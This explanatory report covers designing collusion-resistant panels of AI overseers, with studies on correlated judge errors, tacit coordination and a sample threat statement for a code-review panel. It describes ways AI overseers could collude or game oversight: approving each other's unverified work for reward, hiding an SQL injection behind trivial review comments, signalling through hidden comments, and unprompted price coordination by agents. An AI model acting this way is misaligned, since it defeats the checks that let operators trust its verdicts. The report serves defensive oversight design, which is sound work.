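# Designing panels of AI overseers that resist collusion

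## Why AI work is checked by several AI overseers, and what collusion among them means

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully check. The problem arises from how developers train these systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method, people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they rate highly. This works only when raters can tell good answers from bad ones, and otherwise it rewards answers that look good. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) distinguish two things people mean by solving the problem. One is a training method that makes honesty the model's best policy, and the other is a check during use that catches a model when it says something false or does something harmful.

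Many proposals of both kinds use other AI systems for part of the checking. An overseer is an AI system that judges, reviews or argues about another AI system's work, and a panel is a group of overseers whose verdicts on one case are combined into a decision. Several overseers cost more than one, but any single model has blind spots and biases, and the hope is that a second will catch what the first misses.

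### Three ways to use more than one overseer

The simplest way to combine the judgments of several overseers is a vote. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) assembled a panel of nine language models from seven developers. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and said whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. One hundred people had already labelled each pair.

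The case for voting goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which says that if every voter does better than chance and votes independently, the majority's accuracy approaches certainty as voters are added. Voting also reduces the effect of any one member's leanings. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), a study of AI systems that reach correct answers to science problems by shortcuts, compares three auditing models on the same 300 solutions. Gemini flagged 26.4% of them, Claude 25.8% and GPT-5.2 46.4%. A majority vote keeps the strictest auditor from deciding every case.

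The theorem depends heavily on reviewers making errors independently. Three reviewers who each miss a flaw one time in ten, for unrelated reasons, will all miss it one time in a thousand. If they always miss the same flaws, the three together catch no more than one would alone. The majority of Kohli's panel agreed with the human label on 72.0% of items, barely more than the best single model's 71.8%. *JuryProbe* (2026), which deals with panels that check factual claims, recommends checking a claim against sources when judges are likely to err together, because their agreement is then poor evidence.

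Overseers can also review each other's work, which helps because a reviewer has not made the author's mistake and has no reason to defend it. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested pairs of AI agents in which each agent checked a Python function for bugs and then accepted or rejected its partner's work. The rule allowed an agent to accept only after reading its partner's complete log. The logs ran from 2,000 to 24,000 characters, but the agents could send each other only 200 characters at a time, in two rounds, so rejecting was the only verdict that complied with the rule. But agents received ten points for each verdict that matched whether the partner's work was in fact correct, so accepting usually had the higher expected reward.

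Pairs that played without the reward never both accepted, but pairs that played with it came to routinely accept each other's unverified work. This routine acceptance happened in 94% of runs across ten models in the earlier study by Shi and colleagues, which supplied the set-up. Cahyono regards the start of the habit as a reasonable adaptation to a rule that nobody could follow, which seems fair. The damage to an operator is the same, though, because an acceptance no longer means that anyone has read the log.

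In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two overseers argue for different answers and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, decides between them. The idea is to discourage lying by giving each debater an opponent that gains from exposing it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known scientific and technical developments, for three turns each. Human judges were right 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% after it. Judges who instead questioned a single adviser arguing for one answer did not improve.

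The results with AI judges were mixed. Accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% when GPT-5.2 judged and fell from 85.3% to 78.9% when Claude Sonnet 4 did, though the fall could be due to chance. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, had already found that debate beats a single adviser whose side is picked at random. It clearly beat a judge answering alone only when the debaters had read a text that the judge had not.

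*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a partial explanation. In its version of debate, one model proposes an answer to a coding or logic problem and a critic agrees or disagrees. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections, while other judges only summarised them. The judges then endorsed wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but it makes sense that a critic has to contribute something the judge lacks.

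Debate requires a different kind of independence than voting does. Two debaters can be copies of one model, as in Carro and colleagues' experiment, as long as one of them finds the flaw and points it out. If both know about the flaw and keep quiet, the judge hears them argue only about other points.

### Collusion, and what only looks like it

Collusion has no settled definition. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) adopts the usual one from economics, in which several actors coordinate to deviate from the rules and gain an advantage at the expense of others. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of how interacting AI systems can go wrong, defines it more broadly as any unwanted cooperation between AI systems. The broader definition suits a designer better because it does not require proof of intent, which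 is hard to establish for an AI system, and because it covers overseers that had no competing interests to begin with. The survey also notes that many approaches to safe AI, including scalable oversight, rely on AI systems not cooperating.

Overseers on a panel collude when they coordinate their verdicts against the designer's purpose, and a group that does so is a coalition. Reviewers also coordinate when they discuss a case and talk one another out of a mistake, but the designer wants them to do that. Idowu and colleagues list telling these two kinds of coordination apart among the field's open problems.

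For example, a company lets three AI reviewers decide whether a change goes into its software. The change makes a database search faster, but it also pastes whatever a user types straight into the database command. This lets an attacker run their own commands, a vulnerability called SQL injection. All three reviewers approve the change.

The reviewers may have arranged it. One messages the other two, they agree to let the change through, and each writes a review that doesn't mention the hole. This is explicit collusion, in which overseers coordinate by communicating. In a similar scenario from *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026), the experimenters instruct a reviewer to write a review that looks thorough but raises only trivial issues, such as inconsistent comment style and missing type hints, while an SQL injection goes through. Mohsin and Rahman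 (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, whose test set includes 1,476 code-review episodes, warn that each message can look fine on its own, with the collusion visible only in the overall pattern. These scenarios show what explicit collusion would look like, but they give little evidence of how often it arises unprompted, because the experimenters ordered it.

Now suppose the reviewers never communicate about the change. The company scores each reviewer on agreement with the final decision, and over many cases each has seen the other two approve nearly everything. Each reviewer notices the hole but approves anyway, because it expects the others to approve and a lone objection would lower its score. This is tacit collusion, in which the overseers coordinate by anticipating or responding to what the others do.

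The standard example of coordination without communication comes from German petrol stations, where profit margins rose after stations adopted pricing software that had no channel for communicating with rivals. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) puts the rise at roughly 36% in markets with two or three sellers. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, citing a 2020 paper, gives 28% for markets with two. The software was much simpler than a language model, but language models can also coordinate silently. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 of them on games that players win by choosing the same option without talking. Two strangers asked to name the same number between 1 and 100, for example, might both pick 100. The models often did as well as people or better, and models from one family matched each other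 more often than mixed groups did. The games openly invite coordination and most harm nobody, so the results show that models can coordinate silently but not whether they would do so against their operator.

Cahyono's reviewers come closer to that. Of the 45 pairs that had begun to accept each other's unverified work, only nine started with an explicit agreement. In one, an agent proposed, "let's agree to accept if our conclusions seem reasonable". Some of the other 36 pairs may have been coordinating tacitly, while in others the two agents may have adapted separately to the same reward. It is hard to tell which from the record of verdicts.

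The three approvals could also be innocent. Each reviewer may have read the change carefully and missed the hole, perhaps because all three run on the same model, learned from the same public code, or trusted the same misleading test report. Shared error means that overseers are wrong on the same cases because of common training, a common model or common evidence, without any coordination. It is common. All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong together on 51 of the 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. "Wrong" here means at odds with the majority of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the 51 may be defensible readings. That would lower the count a little, but it would not make the judges more independent. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) cites a study by the AI company Anthropic that found a similar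 pattern in agents at work. Agents built on the same model made correlated choices, so one poor decision tended to repeat across many of them.

The company sees the same votes in all three versions of the story, but the versions differ in whether a reviewer's verdict depends on the other reviewers. To test for this, the company could show one reviewer the change again and convince it that nobody else will vote. A reviewer that approved only to stay in line with the others would no longer have a reason to approve, while one that cannot see the hole would approve again. The test is imperfect because a reviewer that wants the hole in the software for its own reasons would also approve again. Copies of one model may also all lean towards approval when in doubt, which makes it hard to tell whether any of them was counting on the rest.

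Explicit collusion, tacit collusion and shared blind spots need different remedies. Cutting off messages between reviewers can stop explicit collusion but does nothing about a shared blind spot. Changing the rewards may break up tacit collusion. A shared blind spot calls for different models or better evidence, and a company that mistakes it for collusion could punish all three reviewers or replace them with new ones that miss the same flaw.

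### Two fields that have long dealt with colluders

Human reviewers at large computer science conferences can collude too. Many of the authors who submit papers also serve as reviewers. Before the conference assigns papers, each reviewer "bids" by marking the papers they would like to review, and the bids strongly influence who gets what. Members of a reviewer ring bid on each other's papers, and those who get them write favourable reviews and push for acceptance. In Times Higher Education's *Researchers ‘plot promotions using conference collusion rings’* (2021), Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, described reviewers who secretly shared the titles of papers before a conference so that favoured researchers would get in. Conferences often hide authors' names from reviewers, so members use the titles to identify which papers to bid on. *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author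 Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding* (Jecmen, Shah and colleagues, 2024) quotes Littman's account, in which members also conceal their ties to the authors and sometimes bid from duplicate accounts. Jecmen and colleagues warn that honest reviewers with shared interests also bid on one another's papers, and that a false accusation can ruin a reputation or get a good paper rejected. The same warning applies to AI panels.

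Public procurement also has a long record of collusion. A government that wants a road built asks firms for sealed bids and relies on competition among them to keep the price down. In bid rigging, as the US Department of Justice explains, the firms agree in advance who will submit the winning bid, so the lowest bid is higher than it would be in a competitive market. The OECD (2025), an intergovernmental body that publishes guidelines on the subject, describes the usual methods. In cover bidding, the firms that have agreed to lose submit bids that are too high or contain terms the buyer is sure to refuse, so that the auction looks competitive. In bid suppression, they stay out or withdraw. In bid rotation, firms take turns winning, and in market allocation, they divide up customers or regions. The winner may pay the losers back through subcontracts or invoices for work that nobody did, and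 cartel members commonly watch one another and punish those who break the agreement. An AI overseer could do the equivalent of cover bidding by raising only trivial problems in a review, or by arguing hard in a debate on every point except the one that matters.

A designer who wants a panel to resist collusion starts by stating who could collude, what they would gain and how likely it is. Before the panel gives any verdicts, the designer chooses which models to use, what evidence to give them, how to assign cases, how much each overseer knows about the others, and what to reward. Once the panel is running, the designer monitors its verdicts for signs of coordination and, where possible, its messages and the models' internal activity. It is best to decide how to respond to an alarm before the first one occurs.

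## Stating who could collude, for what gain, and how likely it is

A threat statement is a short document that a designer writes before a panel starts work. It covers which overseers could collude, what they would gain, how they could coordinate, what an outsider could observe, and how likely the designer thinks collusion is. Security engineers write a similar document, called a threat model, before they choose defences.

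The designer first identifies the decision that the panel protects, then counts how many overseers would have to collude to corrupt that decision. If a software change needs two approvals out of three, any two overseers can pass bad code. If it needs all three, passing bad code takes every overseer, but any one of them can block good code.

The gain from colluding sometimes comes from the designer's own scoring rule, for instance when it rewards judges for agreeing. It can also come from outside the panel, as when a judge runs on the same model as the agent whose code it reads.

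Idowu and colleagues collect the conditions that economists have found help self-interested parties keep collusion going. Collusion is easier to sustain when a small group meets repeatedly, its members can see what the others do, the gains are large and shared, and newcomers find it hard to get in. It also helps if members can catch and punish cheats and outside monitoring is weak. A fixed panel of three overseers that read one another's verdicts already meets several of these conditions.

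The statement should also name exact model versions. Idowu and colleagues point out that when a developer changes an AI agent slightly and redeploys it, it is unclear whether it is still the same agent. An estimate of how one version behaves alongside other agents may not hold for the next version.

### Four coalitions to consider

| Coalition | What the members gain | How they could coordinate | What an outsider could observe |
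| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge with judge | A higher score for agreeing, less work per case, or an outcome that both favour | Messages, sight of earlier votes, or a default that each expects the other to follow | Judges agree on wrong verdicts, and a judge's verdict changes when it cannot see the others' |
| Judge with the system judged | Approval for the system judged; for the judge, a later favour or an outcome that both want | A note or phrase hidden in the work, or a style that the judge recognises | One judge is lenient towards one system, and less so after someone rewords the work |
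| Reviewers who approve each other | Each gets its own work accepted | An agreed swap, or a habit of returning favours | Approvals run in both directions, and reviews show little sign of reading |
| Debater with debater | A flaw that both want hidden stays hidden, or both avoid a costly argument | Silence on the same point, or signals inside the public argument | The debate covers minor points and omits a flaw that each debater names when asked alone |

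Reviewers who approve each other, like the pairs in Cahyono's experiment, have the most obvious motive to collude, and debaters have the least obvious. If the judge picks one winner, the debaters cannot both gain from the verdict, so the gain has to come from something else, which might be a preference that two copies of one model share or a reward for something other than winning. Collusion between debaters is also the hardest to observe, because an observer has to notice an argument that neither debater made.

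### What agents do with a private channel

These coalitions are a more serious concern if AI agents coordinate without being told to. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with teams of language-model agents in three simulated workplaces. In the hospital simulation, most agents run departments that schedule patients, and one agent, the provisioner, moves supplies between hospitals. In the software team, each agent claims a task from a shared list, and the team loses points when two agents claim the same one. In the third, agents schedule meetings. The agents discuss their plans for several rounds and then act.

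A formula gives the team's score and each agent's share of it, so the experimenters can calculate what an agent would have scored had it acted differently. An agent's regret is the best score it could have reached by changing only its own action, minus the score it got. Coalition advantage is the average regret of the agents outside the coalition minus the average regret of those inside. For example, if two colluding engineers each fall 1 point short of their best and their four colleagues each fall 5 points short, the coalition advantage is 4. As a second measure, GPT-5.4 rated the agents' messages for collusion from 0 to 5.

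Nakamura and colleagues then opened a private channel between two randomly chosen agents, whose ordinary instructions did not hint at collusion. Across 19 models, the collusion rating of the messages rose by an average of 0.51 points (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). Coalition advantage rose by 0.31 (−0.52 to 1.19), so the channel may have had no effect on it. About 58% of the models (11 of 19) gained some advantage, close to the nine or ten expected if each had an even chance of gaining.

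One model, GPT-4.1-mini, did show a gain in a longer test. Over 50 paired runs, its coalition advantage rose by 2.18, and the interval just excludes zero. The team had picked this model because its effect looked large in the first round, so they are right to call the result exploratory.

The rise in collusive talk is statistically stronger, but its meaning is less clear. In one example message from the paper, an agent claims a task that suits it, suggests another for its partner and proposes that they avoid duplicates, which could be ordinary cooperation. The channel also gave the pair extra room to talk, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of more communication. One of their three rating scales lists secrecy as a mark of strong collusion, which may have raised the ratings.

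The models colluded more effectively when the prompt told the pair to maximise its joint score, and 15 of the 19 gained an advantage. Even then, some agents planned to collude but failed to follow through, which the paper calls "collusion on paper". Agents running on Kimi K2 did little better even when the colluders acted first and could have taken the best tasks.

In the hospital, coalitions that included the provisioner also achieved their aims more reliably than coalitions of departments, because the provisioner controlled supplies that everyone needed. The nearest equivalent on a panel is a lead judge who breaks ties or summarises the case for the others, so a threat statement should first consider coalitions that include that judge.

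*Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a case that Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, published in February 2026. In a simulated business, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common price levels to rival agents on its own initiative and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked". Xinhua's *Study says OpenAI-linked AI agents used wiki to communicate, collaborate* (2026) reports that in September 2026 researchers found that AI agents, probably OpenAI's, had shared answers to their tasks on a public wiki. Such cases show that agents sometimes coordinate without being told to, but not how often.

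### Convergence without any channel

Removing the private channel would not stop overseers from converging on the same verdict. Aharon and colleagues ran matching games that indicate roughly how much convergence to expect and where it comes from.

They used 28 multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had asked people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Players received one of three instructions: pick an option, guess what a partner picked, or try to choose the same option as the partner. The score is the chance that two randomly drawn players gave the same answer, multiplied by the number of options. Random choice scores about 1, and perfect agreement on a question with five options scores 5.

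On the Amsterdam questions, people scored 1.12 when they simply picked and 1.85 when they tried to match. Three of Meta's Llama models, pooled, scored 2.02 when picking and 2.24 when trying to match. On the Nottingham questions, people went from 1.20 to 2.18 and the Llama models from 2.21 to 2.50. Trying to match helps people a great deal because they start near chance, but it adds little for the models, which already agree without being asked to.

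Part of the reason is that the experimenters ran each model many times, so a model often interacted with copies of itself, while every person was different. But the members of a panel of copies also interact with copies of themselves. Much of their agreement will come from shared habits, and a designer needs to know how much before treating any of it as suspicious.

Models from one family agree more because their answers vary less. They can also agree on options that a person would not expect. Offered the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people tended to choose 2000, while many models chose 1979, the only prime number. More reasoning did not help models match each other's choices. GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, often reasoned at length and then took the first option on the list. Models often explained this choice by saying that another model would probably do the same. This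 reasoning is tacit coordination in the strict sense, but the method is crude and fails when each player sees the options in a different order.

Another of the games is closer to debate, because the players' interests partly conflict. Two players divide valuable disks on a board without communicating. If both assign a disk to the same player, that player gets its value. If they disagree, both lose a fifth of its value. GPT-oss-120B behaved much like a cooperative player and contested few disks. Two debaters could similarly avoid attacking each other's weak points. However, the game penalises conflict, whereas a debate should reward it, so this only suggests what might happen in a debate.

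### What pricing agents add

Economists studied collusion among algorithms before language models could act as agents. Calvano and colleagues (2020) simulated sellers that set prices by Q-learning, a simple method of learning from trial and error. As Idowu and colleagues recount, the sellers learned to charge more than the competitive price although they could not communicate and nobody had programmed them to collude. Fish and colleagues (2024) found the same with language models, and rewording the prompt changed how far prices rose but did not stop them from rising.

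Both studies mostly used identical or nearly identical sellers. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, asked what happens when the sellers differ. Their model has two sellers that charge a high price as long as both have done so, and switch to the competitive price for good once either undercuts the other. Let C be a seller's profit per period while the collusion lasts, D its profit in the period when it undercuts its partner, and N its profit per period afterwards. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight it gives to the next period's profit relative to this one's. Colluding forever is worth C/(1 − δ), and undercutting is worth D + δN/(1 − δ). The seller keeps colluding if

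δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N).

With profits of 10 from colluding, 14 from undercutting and 6 from competing, the threshold is (14 − 10)/(14 − 6), or 0.5. Both sellers must meet it, so one impatient seller can end the arrangement. A seller that cannot see its partner's prices also has trouble detecting an undercut, which weakens the threat of retaliation that sustains collusion.

The experiments used agents based on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Their prompts told them to maximise profit over a long or short horizon and did not mention collusion.

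| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
| --- | --- |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one impatient | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| Patient agent and a Q-learning seller that still learns | 8% |
| Patient agent and a Q-learning seller that has stopped learning | 2% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
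| Two patient agents, one on a larger model than the other | 21% |

Differences in horizon, data and type of algorithm weakened collusion, but a difference in model size did not. The larger model set the price and the smaller one followed. Pairing the large and small versions of one model would therefore probably give a panel little protection. Three sellers also raised prices more than two did, although they took longer to do so, and collusion faded only with four or five. A panel of three may be too small for its size to protect against collusion. In further tests with GPT-5-mini, Keppo and colleagues found that agents responded to an explicit instruction to avoid collusion, which is easy to add to an overseer's prompt.

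These percentages do not apply directly to panels, because a seller that undercuts its partner wins customers at once, while an overseer may gain nothing by defecting. If the designer rewards agreement with the final decision, D is smaller than C. An overseer then does better by colluding at any level of patience, and the coalition needs no threat of punishment to last.

### Drexler's argument that designers can make collusion hard

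Some AI safety researchers doubt that panels can restrain very capable systems at all, since all the members might collude against the people relying on them. K. Eric Drexler disputes this. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, argues that people could get trustworthy answers from systems none of which they trust individually, by having different systems propose answers and criticise them. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, a later essay, reprints the argument and lists six conditions that affect how easily such systems collude:

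- Small groups collude more easily than large ones.
- Collusion is easier when it can succeed without everyone. A majority vote tolerates a dissenter, but one critic with good evidence can spoil a coalition if the designer acts on that evidence.
- Similar systems, with shared histories and objectives, collude more easily than diverse ones with opposed objectives.
- Free communication helps a coalition, and narrow, controlled channels hinder it.
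- Repeated decisions that the members can observe help them coordinate. One-off decisions with little visibility do not.
- A coalition benefits when every member knows that these circumstances hold, and suffers when members lack that shared knowledge.

Drexler adds that resistance to collusion comes largely as a by-product of good engineering, because designers have ordinary reasons to choose the arrangements that hinder it. Diverse systems produce better answers, diverse critics catch more errors, and a fixed model that handles each problem from scratch gives more stable results.

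The argument rests on elementary game theory, and the evidence on AI agents supports some parts of it better than others. Keppo and colleagues' results fit the conditions on numbers and visibility, but their pairing of a large and a small model suggests that some kinds of diversity do not help. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on interacting AI systems, still lists general results on what makes AI collusion easier or harder as work it would like to fund.

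One reply to Drexler is that if twenty very intelligent systems would all do better by cooperating, they have a strong incentive to find a way, and less intelligent people should not count on having blocked every route. Each system might predict how the others reason and cooperate with those it expects to cooperate in return. This is a reasonable worry about superintelligent systems, but it does not establish that collusion is inevitable, which is the claim Drexler set out to refute. Drexler needs only some arrangement that prevents collusion, while a designer has the harder task of making sure a particular panel does.

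The other reply applies to weaker systems too. Copies of one model, or models with similar training, may already want the same outcome, in which case they have nothing to negotiate. For example, two copies that both lean towards approving their own model's code don't need to know about each other. In the pricing model, a seller is tempted to undercut because it wants its own profit, but an overseer that shares its partner's aim has no such temptation. Making decisions one-off or hiding past votes removes the threat of retaliation, which these overseers don't need in order to collude.

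This second reply matters more for panels that designers can build today, since using one model in several roles is cheap and convenient. But copies still need to communicate if their plan depends on something only one of them knows, such as which of forty changes contains the hole. The experiments so far also give good evidence that similar models share habits, but much less evidence that they share aims that conflict with their operator's. Even so, designers would be prudent to count copies as one overseer when working out how many overseers it takes to corrupt a decision.

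### A threat statement for a code review panel

Suppose the company with the SQL injection problem uses three judges. Two run on Model A and the third on Model B, from another developer. The coding agent that writes most of the changes also runs on Model A. A change needs two approvals to pass. The judges share a comment thread, see earlier votes before casting their own, and earn points for matching the final decision. No study gives a rate of collusion for a panel like this, so the likelihoods below are rough rankings. The company's statement could read as follows.

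> We want to keep any change with a serious security hole out of the software. Two approvals are enough to let a change in, and two judges run on Model A, so one shared leaning could produce both. The first threat is that judges follow the earlier votes, which they can see without exchanging messages. Any two judges could do this to gain points for matching the decision and to avoid a full review. We would see later judges agree with the first more often than they do when they vote blind. We rate the likelihood as high because our scoring rewards this, and Cahyono's reviewers fell into a similar habit under a reward that favoured acceptance. The second threat is that the Model A judges favour the Model A coding agent, either to approve code they would have written themselves or to get an outcome that all three copies want. They could recognise the agent's style or respond to a comment hidden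 in the code. We would see them pass flawed changes from this agent that they reject when we reword the code and remove the agent's name. We rate the likelihood as moderate for a shared leaning and low for a deliberate plan, but we have not measured either. The third threat is that two judges agree in the thread to pass a change, for the same points as in the first threat or for an outcome that both want. We can read the thread, but an agreement may look like ordinary discussion. We rate the likelihood as low while the thread is the only channel. A private channel would raise it, since agents in *COLOSSEUM* talked more collusively when they had one, though they did not reliably gain by it. We also need to rule out the innocent explanation that all three judges missed the same hole, which we expect to happen more often than any of the threats and which would produce the same votes. We do not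 cover traded approvals or agreements to leave an argument out, because the judges submit no code of their own and do not debate. We will revise this statement if either developer updates a model, if the coding agent moves to Model B, if the judges gain a new way to communicate, or if we change how we score them.

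## Choosing overseers and evidence so that they do not fail together

Suppose five judges are each right 80% of the time. If they err independently, the majority is right in 94.2% of cases. Now suppose that all five share one verdict on half the cases, perhaps because they have the same blind spot, and vote independently on the rest. On the shared cases the panel is only as accurate as one judge, so its overall accuracy falls to 87.1%. A unanimous verdict from this panel is wrong 15% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for independent judges.

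The effective panel size expresses this loss as a number of judges. It is the number of independent judges whose average vote would be as reliable as the real panel's. For n judges it equals

n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

where r is the average correlation between two judges' errors: 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err on the same cases. The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each judge's error has variance v, the average of m independent errors has variance v/m, while the average of n correlated ones has variance v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the formula. In the example r is 0.5, so five judges count as 1.67. As n grows the result approaches 1/r, so even a thousand such judges would count as fewer than two.

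### How far language models err together

The nine judges that Kohli tested had an average error correlation of 0.39, which gives the panel an effective size of 2.18 independent judges. Panels of five of these judges already had an effective size of 1.96 on average. When all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of items, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors were independent. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation, except for one method that helped on some data and hurt on other data.

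Adding more judges does not solve the problem. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, ran 32 models on similar tasks and again found an effective size of about two. The same models were worth somewhat more, between 2.3 and 3.8 people, when the aim was to reproduce the spread of human opinion on each item and not just the majority label.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence, covering more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. On another set, with more options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models agreed more on their errors when they came from the same company or had the same underlying architecture. More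 accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when their companies and architectures differed.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend using a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two very accurate models often agree because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy from the observed agreement, then divides the result by the largest value it could take. Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when different developers had built them. This complicates the choice for a designer, who would normally want the most capable overseers available.

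Those models are now old, but newer ones also fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on competition maths problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted that all 67 would be wrong on 2.3%.

Chen also proves that correlations between pairs of judges do not determine how often a whole panel fails. For example, two panels might each have three judges that are wrong half the time. In the first panel, no judge is wrong in a quarter of cases, and each of the three possible pairs is wrong in another quarter. In the second, each judge is wrong alone in a quarter of cases, and all three are wrong in the remaining quarter. Any two judges err together in a quarter of cases in both panels, so every correlation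 is zero, but only the second panel ever fails as a whole. A designer should therefore count the cases on which every overseer fails, as well as computing the effective size.

Some of this correlation may come from the test rather than the models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), a study of rough numerical estimates, points out that peculiar questions and mistakes in the answer key would also make models err together. Kohli found that question difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, accounted for only 6.8% of the lost accuracy on the main dataset. Faulty answer keys are harder to rule out, and they would make panels look worse than they are.

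### How much mixing model families helps

A panel of copies of one model is little better than a single copy. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) had 28 models approve or reject items in four tasks, including code review. Sampling the same model three times and taking the majority vote barely reduced its errors.

Different models from one family do better than copies of one model, and models from different families usually do a little better still. The table gives error correlations from four studies, including *SynthAVE* (2026), which used panels of judges to check product data for online shops, and *FORUM* (2026), in which models located objects in images. The last column applies the formula above to a panel of five.

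| Study | Correlation within a family | Correlation across families | Effective size of five judges, one family → mixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kohli | 0.44 | 0.39 | 1.8 → 2.0 |
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 | 1.6 → 1.8 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 | 1.9 → 2.0 |
| *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 0.34 | 1.6 → 2.1 |
| *FORUM* | 0.62 | 0.47 | 1.4 → 1.7 |

Mixing families therefore adds at most about half an effective judge to a panel of five, and sometimes less than a tenth. Judges from different families are also not always less correlated than judges from the same family. In Kohli's results, the three most correlated pairs of judges all crossed families, and keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the panel's effective size to 1.93. After adjusting for capability, Li and Hai could not establish that models from the same family shared more errors on bad cases than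 other models did.

The effect of combining different models on accuracy depends on whether they are about equally good. When Chen combined three models of similar accuracy, they beat three samples of the best model by 2.7 percentage points on average. When Chen combined models regardless of accuracy, the majority vote of three did worse than the best of them, by 10 points on hard questions, because two weak models can outvote a strong one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models scored 84.3% and the best single model scored 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer. But a designer needs cases with known answers to find out which model is best, and without them a vote may be the safer choice.

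Voting helped much more in one experiment in *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026). Four models from different developers each attempted 30 competition maths problems, and Liu used their agreement to choose among twelve attempts by one of them. This picked a right answer 56.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% for the most common answer among the twelve. The gain on graduate science questions was only 2.6 points and could be due to chance. Liu argues that independently trained models make different mistakes in maths, so wrong votes are split among several answers while right votes go to the same one. Overseers that can only approve or reject have just one wrong answer available, so their wrong votes cannot be split. Asking each overseer to work out the result itself, or to name the specific flaw, might recover some of the benefit.

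Designers do better to choose overseers by their measured errors than by their makers. They run the candidates on cases with known answers, record which ones each gets wrong, and look for an accurate combination with few shared errors. In Kohli's data, the effective size settled after about 200 cases. Li and colleagues started from panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and swapped at most two members. This raised the effective size, on their measure based on human opinion, by 25% to 56%, and raised accuracy slightly. The members they removed were among the six best judges individually but duplicated other strong judges, while the replacements ranked 15th or lower.

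Judges can also favour systems that resemble them. Goel and colleagues found that nine judges all gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for those models' accuracy. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reports that judges from all four model families it tested favoured their own family. The company in the earlier example, which has two Model A judges reviewing a Model A coding agent, should replace at least one of those judges.

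### Giving overseers different evidence

Even very different models will make the same mistake if they all rely on the same wrong document. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of AI agents on long tasks, concludes that a judge adds the most when it reads evidence that the agent did not use.

In a simple model from *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026), each document adds its own independent error to the judgment of anyone who reads it, and each judge averages over the documents it reads. If all judges read the same number of documents, the correlation between two judges' errors is the share of documents they have in common. Five judges that read the same four documents have a correlation of 1 and count as one judge. If each instead reads one shared document and three of its own, the correlation is 0.25 and they count as 2.5 independent judges. This improvement is larger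 than any in the table, but habits that judges share from training, which the model leaves out, would reduce it.

Splitting the evidence can also make judges miss flaws that only show up when one reader compares two documents, such as a specification and the code meant to follow it. In code review, all the judges probably need to see the change itself. One could also get the test results, another the specification, and a third the output of a program that traces what happens to user input.

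### Combining verdicts when some sets can fail together

Panels usually combine verdicts by requiring a certain number of approvals, and the right number depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If letting a security hole through is much worse than delaying a good change, the panel should require more than a majority. In Li and Hai's experiment, majority voting had an average loss of 60.3 on a scale that weighed both mistakes. Most of the improvement came from choosing the threshold based on the severity of each mistake, which reduced the loss to 52.5 while assuming independent errors. Taking the correlations between errors into account reduced it further, to 50.8.

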